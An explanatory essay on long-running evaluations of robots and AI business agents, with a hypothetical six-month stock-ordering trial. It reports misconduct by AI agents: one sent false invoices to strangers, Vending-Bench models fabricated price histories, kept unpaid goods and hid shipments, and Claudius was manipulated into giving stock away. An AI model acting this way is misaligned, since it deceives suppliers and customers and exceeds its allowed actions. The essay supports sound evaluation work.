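*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), from the robot maker Astribot, describes an assistant program that remembers users' preferences and passes their requests to one or more robots. Despite its title, the paper does not report a long trial. The team tested the program on 483 written requests. With the strongest language models, it picked the right robot skill for 89 to 94 percent of the requests that called for one. The paper presents physical tasks, such as clearing a table and packing a backpack, as demonstrations instead of repeated trials. Each time the navigation software restarts, an operator has to drive the robot to a marked spot so it can find its position on the map. In a long deployment, each restart would count as human help.

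Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a better test of unfamiliar surroundings. A language model controls a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes and can keep only the notes and code it writes. It then makes ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting, layout and details, such as another melody to play on a toy piano. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

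The average of 61 percent is a poor guide to most of the tasks. Astra's results fall into three groups:

| Tasks | Successes |
|---|---|
| Toy piano, abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor, walking to a goal | 40 of 40 |
| Chess, box to shelf, dishwasher, pouring water through a coffee filter, watering plants | 21 of 50 |
| Laundry | 0 of 10 |

No model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes across all models. Someone who wants a robot for housework would learn more from these two results than from the overall score.

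Scores on real robots depend just as much on the choice of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives three leading models scores of 79, 78 and 75 on the firm's test with physical robot arms, and the firm was already preparing harder tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on another real-robot benchmark. Each finished task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing. Playground's projections imply that these figures include the failed attempts, so a single attempt took about three minutes and cost about $11.50.

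The robotics company XDOF repeats each of 16 two-armed tasks 30 times on real robots, and people mark every failed grasp and collision. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate was 41.2 percent, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. With 480 attempts per model, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

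These tests change the objects or the room, but each attempt starts from a fresh setup. They can't show how well a robot would work after three months in the same home, with a worn gripper, moved furniture and objects it misplaced the week before.

### Software agents in real shops

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested software agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent by November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The projects vary widely, but each ends when the agent hands in its work. An agent that runs a business also has to deal with the results of its earlier decisions.

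In 2025, Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The safety-testing company Andon Labs built the equipment and stocked the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. A follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the business later expanded to New York and London and that loss-making weeks became rare.

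The improvement has too many possible causes to credit to better models alone. Anthropic changed the model twice, rewrote the instructions and added tools, including one that always showed what the shop had paid for each item. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. A second agent, added as a manager, was less useful. After it started, discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also grown tired of asking for discounts. People kept rescuing the agents from awkward situations too, but Anthropic does not say how often.

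Early results were misleading at a Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in April 2026 with Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, in charge. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of over $4,000 in the first 14 days. Mona had also made two unusual deals worth a total of $1,269, one for 300 prepaid coffees and one to name a pastry after a company. If the revenue includes these deals, they made up almost a third of it.

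*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by 12 May the café had taken in only $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Losses in the first month prove little, because setting up a café is expensive. In November, however, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many days, running the agent cost at least as much as the café took in.

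Some of the waste came from mistakes that built up over time. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee suggested to reporters that old orders had dropped out of Mona's context window, the limited amount of text a language model can process at once. A test that reset before each order would not have exposed this fault. It is harder to say how much of the loss Mona caused, because there was no similar café with a human manager for comparison.

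Andon Labs also has a store in San Francisco, run by an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease, and predicted a profit within three months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises the account of a reporter who visited in September and found no customers and fast-growing losses, though a single visit is weak evidence about sales. Luna hired two full-time workers to run the shop floor, but according to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

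Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* compares three models across 15 online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours without human help.

| Model | Businesses | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 1 | $256 |

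The model with the smallest losses sold nothing, and a program that spent nothing would have lost less than any of the three. Fable would have ranked first by sales. Three days is too short to judge a new business by either measure, since most have to spend money before they earn any.

Profit also doesn't measure harm to other people. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything, and nearly all were idle most of the time. One agent sent so many emails that providers blocked it, so it invoiced strangers instead for over $12,000 of work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. The agents' accounts showed these invoices only as a failure to earn money.

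### Two drives on Mars

A generalist model had a much smaller role in driving the Perseverance rover on 8 and 10 December 2025. The rover followed waypoints that Anthropic's Claude models had chosen using the same kind of images and data that human planners use. According to JPL, the AI identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples from orbital photographs and slope data, then laid out a continuous path with waypoints along it.

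Before sending the drive commands to Mars, JPL's engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 metres on the second.

The rover's older software still chose the exact path between waypoints. JPL's animation of the second drive shows this software building a height map from the rover's own data and comparing several possible paths. The drive took two and a half hours and averaged about 98 metres per hour, close to the rover's usual speed when it drives itself.

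This arrangement limited the harm a bad waypoint could do. If the AI had planned a route through a large rock that was invisible from orbit, the rover could have driven around it or stopped. Sand was more of a risk because the rover's software cannot detect it. If the AI had missed a patch, the main remaining protection would have been the rule that stops the rover when its wheels slip too much. The virtual rover was meant to check that the commands worked with the flight software. It could not have revealed soil looser than it looked, like the soil at Summerland Trail.

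Anthropic also found in its own robot tests that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller trained in advance. *Robot-Use Agents*, a researcher's essay, adds that language models respond slowly and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, especially where safety is critical. Leaving the metre-by-metre driving to proven software avoids much of these problems.

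The two drives show that a generalist model can do one planning job inside a mature system, but they are little evidence of how reliably it can do so. Even if half of all such drives failed, two in a row would succeed 25 percent of the time. JPL could learn more by having the model and human planners separately plan the same 50 drives, then recording how many waypoints engineers had to change in each plan and how many of the model's and the humans' plans failed in simulation.

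### What a long evaluation should record

A team should state the operating limits before it tests an agent, because those limits affect how good the results look. Claudius could pay for things only through a human, so its record is no evidence of how well it would have handled a company credit card. The rules of Andon Labs' 77-hour test banned unsolicited messages, which caused much of the trouble in Bottleneck Labs' experiment. As with robots, the record should also include requests that the agent declines and requests that its operators withhold from it.

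The team should then report results separately for each important condition. For a household robot, these might be kinds of object and room; for a shop agent, ordinary orders, supply problems and attempts to deceive it. The team should choose the conditions in advance, since anyone who divides up the data afterwards can usually find a category in which the agent did well.

Besides rescuing the agent, people may help it by approving purchases, carrying boxes, correcting its records or telling it that eggs explode in a high-speed oven. Recording how long people spend helping, as well as how often they intervene, shows whether the agent saves any labour. Evaluators can record the physical work that people were expected to do separately, so that it doesn't obscure how often the agent's decisions needed correcting.

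Software versions matter because a newer model can do worse. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has models run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores them on their final bank balance. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged $9,235 over six. The difference is smaller than Opus 5's reported margin of $2,094, so it may be chance, but these results give no evidence that the upgrade helped.

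Keeping one version of the agent throughout makes the results easiest to interpret, but it isn't always sensible, for example if the old version has a security flaw or its developer withdraws it. If the version changes, the team should log every change to the model, its instructions and its tools, and repeat a fixed set of tests after each one. It should also repeat the tests on a regular schedule even when nobody has changed anything, because suppliers alter their websites and the agent's own notes accumulate.

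To measure recovery, a team can deliberately cause small failures, such as a wrong delivery, and time how long the agent takes to notice and correct them. The team should also run a simple baseline alongside the agent, as the Quebec team did with wheel and inertial measurements. For an agent that handles money, the baseline could be a fixed rule or doing nothing.

### An example lasting six months

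Suppose a company with 12 small shops is considering using an agent to order their stock. It plans a 26-week trial from January to June. An order fails if the wrong goods arrive, the shop runs out, the company overpays or a person has to cancel it. The company's robustness claim is that no more than 3 percent of orders will fail overall, and no more than 10 percent in any one condition.

The agent may buy only from approved suppliers, may spend at most $500 per order and may not sign contracts. The baseline is a rule that reorders an item whenever its stock falls below a fixed level.

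The company sorts the shops into six pairs of similar shops and tosses a coin to decide which shop in each pair gets the agent. Every shop keeps the same system for all 26 weeks. Swapping the systems each week would let the fixed rule use up the agent's surplus napkins, so the agent's mistakes would never accumulate. With five orders per shop per week, each system places 780 orders.

The trial then runs as follows:

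1. **Before the first week**, the team freezes the agent's model, instructions and tools, and tests it on 60 recorded cases, 20 for each condition. The agent cannot send real orders during these tests.
2. **Every day**, staff log each order, each refusal and each minute they spend helping.
3. **Every week**, someone reads 20 of the agent's conversations with suppliers in full.
4. **Every four weeks**, the team repeats the 60 cases twice, once with the agent's memory empty and once with its accumulated notes. If it does worse only with the notes, the notes are probably the problem.
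5. **Every month**, colleagues make ten attempts to deceive the agent, such as sending a false invoice or claiming to have the owner's permission. They use ordinary channels so that the agent is less likely to recognise a test.
6. **Also every month**, the team stages one fault in a pair of shops, such as 40 unwanted boxes or six hours without stock records. It notes who discovers the fault, how long that takes and when stock returns to normal.
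7. **After week 13**, the team may install one planned upgrade. It runs the 60 cases on both versions and reports the 390 orders before the upgrade separately from the 390 after it.

The results here are invented. The failure rates for deception come from the 60 staged attempts because real attempts were too rare to give a useful rate.

| Condition | Share of orders | Agent failures | Fixed rule failures |
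|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | 90% | 1% | 2% |
| Supplier out of stock or price changed | 8% | 10% | 40% |
| Someone tries to deceive the system | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| All orders, weighted by share | 100% | 2.3% | 5.0% |

The agent meets the overall target and fails less than half as often as the fixed rule. But it misses the target for deception by a wide margin, so the robustness claim is false. The fixed rule does not read messages, so they cannot mislead it, but it also cannot adjust when a supplier explains a shortage.

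Suppose people learn that the agent is easy to fool, and attempts at deception rise from 2 to 20 percent of orders, replacing ordinary ones. The agent's overall failure rate rises to 7.5 percent, while the rule's stays at 5.0 percent. The company could keep the agent for supply problems and require a phone call to a known number before the agent acts on any unusual request. It would then need to test that combination and measure the extra time people spend on the calls.

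The log of human help could also change the decision. If staff spend two minutes approving each of the agent's 780 orders and half an hour on each of 12 rescues, the approvals take 26 hours and the rescues take six. Reporting only the rescues would leave out about four-fifths of the staff time.

Orders from the same shop are not independent, so the fairest comparison is between pairs of shops. If the two systems were equally good, the agent would have a 1 in 64 chance of doing better in all six pairs, so that result would be fairly strong evidence in its favour. It would have about an 11 percent chance of doing better in at least five pairs, which is too high to rule out luck. The trial can therefore detect a consistent advantage but not a small one. It also doesn't cover December, when a shop's orders may look quite different.

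Reading conversations every week helps catch failures that the order log does not show. If 2 percent of conversations contain a false statement to a supplier, a sample of 20 will include none of them about two times in three. Over the whole trial, the 520 conversations should contain about ten such statements, enough for the company to investigate.

### How well the comparison with robots holds

The statistical lessons from robot deployments also apply to software agents. Ten thousand orders placed during one quiet month can be as repetitive as ten thousand position estimates from one afternoon, and an average can hide a rare condition in a shop's data as easily as in a Mars rover's.

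Agents and robots also fail in some similar ways. One employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price agreed in advance. The agent managing Claudius called the approach innovative, and both were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. An agent can therefore recognise that a request is new without recognising that it is risky, just as a robot's monitor can flag an unusual image without determining whether it signals danger.

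The managing agent did not help with the onions. Anthropic notes that the agent shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both used the same underlying model. Similarly, Perseverance's repeated position calculations can all contain the same mistake.

However, generalist models have much broader training than most field robots. The first CropFollow network failed at gaps between corn plants partly because its training images contained no such gaps. A large language model has probably processed text about floods, strikes and closed roads, and it can read a notice about why conditions have changed. These advantages should make many unfamiliar conditions less of a problem, and may make a long list of separate tests unnecessary. But an agent can have relevant knowledge and fail to use it. Mona ordered eggs that nobody at the café could cook, even though the underlying model had almost certainly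 processed thousands of recipes.

The speed of progress is a stronger objection to long trials. Nine of the ten best robot-control programs in Playground's ranking were less than three months old in November 2026, so a six-month trial could produce a precise result for a model that nobody still uses. Playground projects that the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks within a year if progress continues at its recent pace, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. A company that expects the faster pace has good reason to prefer short tests of every new version.

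The 60 recorded cases, the fixed rule, the log of human work and the procedures that helped an earlier version all remain useful after an upgrade. Software is also easier to test repeatedly than a robot in snow. A team can give two versions the same case and run hundreds of copies in parallel, or simulate a year of business. But short tests and simulations cannot replace the full months-long trial, because they leave out things such as which mistakes build up and how customers behave once they know the agent.

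The comparison with outdoor robots is probably weakest for customers, who, unlike snow, search for weaknesses in the software. When Anthropic's staff tired of asking Claudius for discounts, they moved on to other tricks, such as convincing it that one of them was the elected chief executive. According to Slashdot, *Wall Street Journal* reporters whom Anthropic had invited to test the system manipulated it into giving away its whole stock. An agent's failure rate can therefore rise because more people have learned what works, even if the agent and the kinds of request it receives stay the same. It can also fall as the novelty wears off. Past performance is a poorer guide than it is for a robot facing another ordinary winter, so testers need to keep trying to deceive the agent for as long as it is in use.

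An agent's failures can also be harder to see than a robot's stuck wheel. On Vending-Bench, Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 made up price histories when negotiating with simulated suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. The test scores models by their bank balance, so successful deception can improve the result. Robot failures can be hard to see too. DROID-SLAM kept producing badly wrong position estimates on smooth snow, but the Quebec team could check them against satellite receivers. No instrument measures whether an agent treated a supplier honestly, so a company has to read the messages and give suppliers a way to complain to a person.
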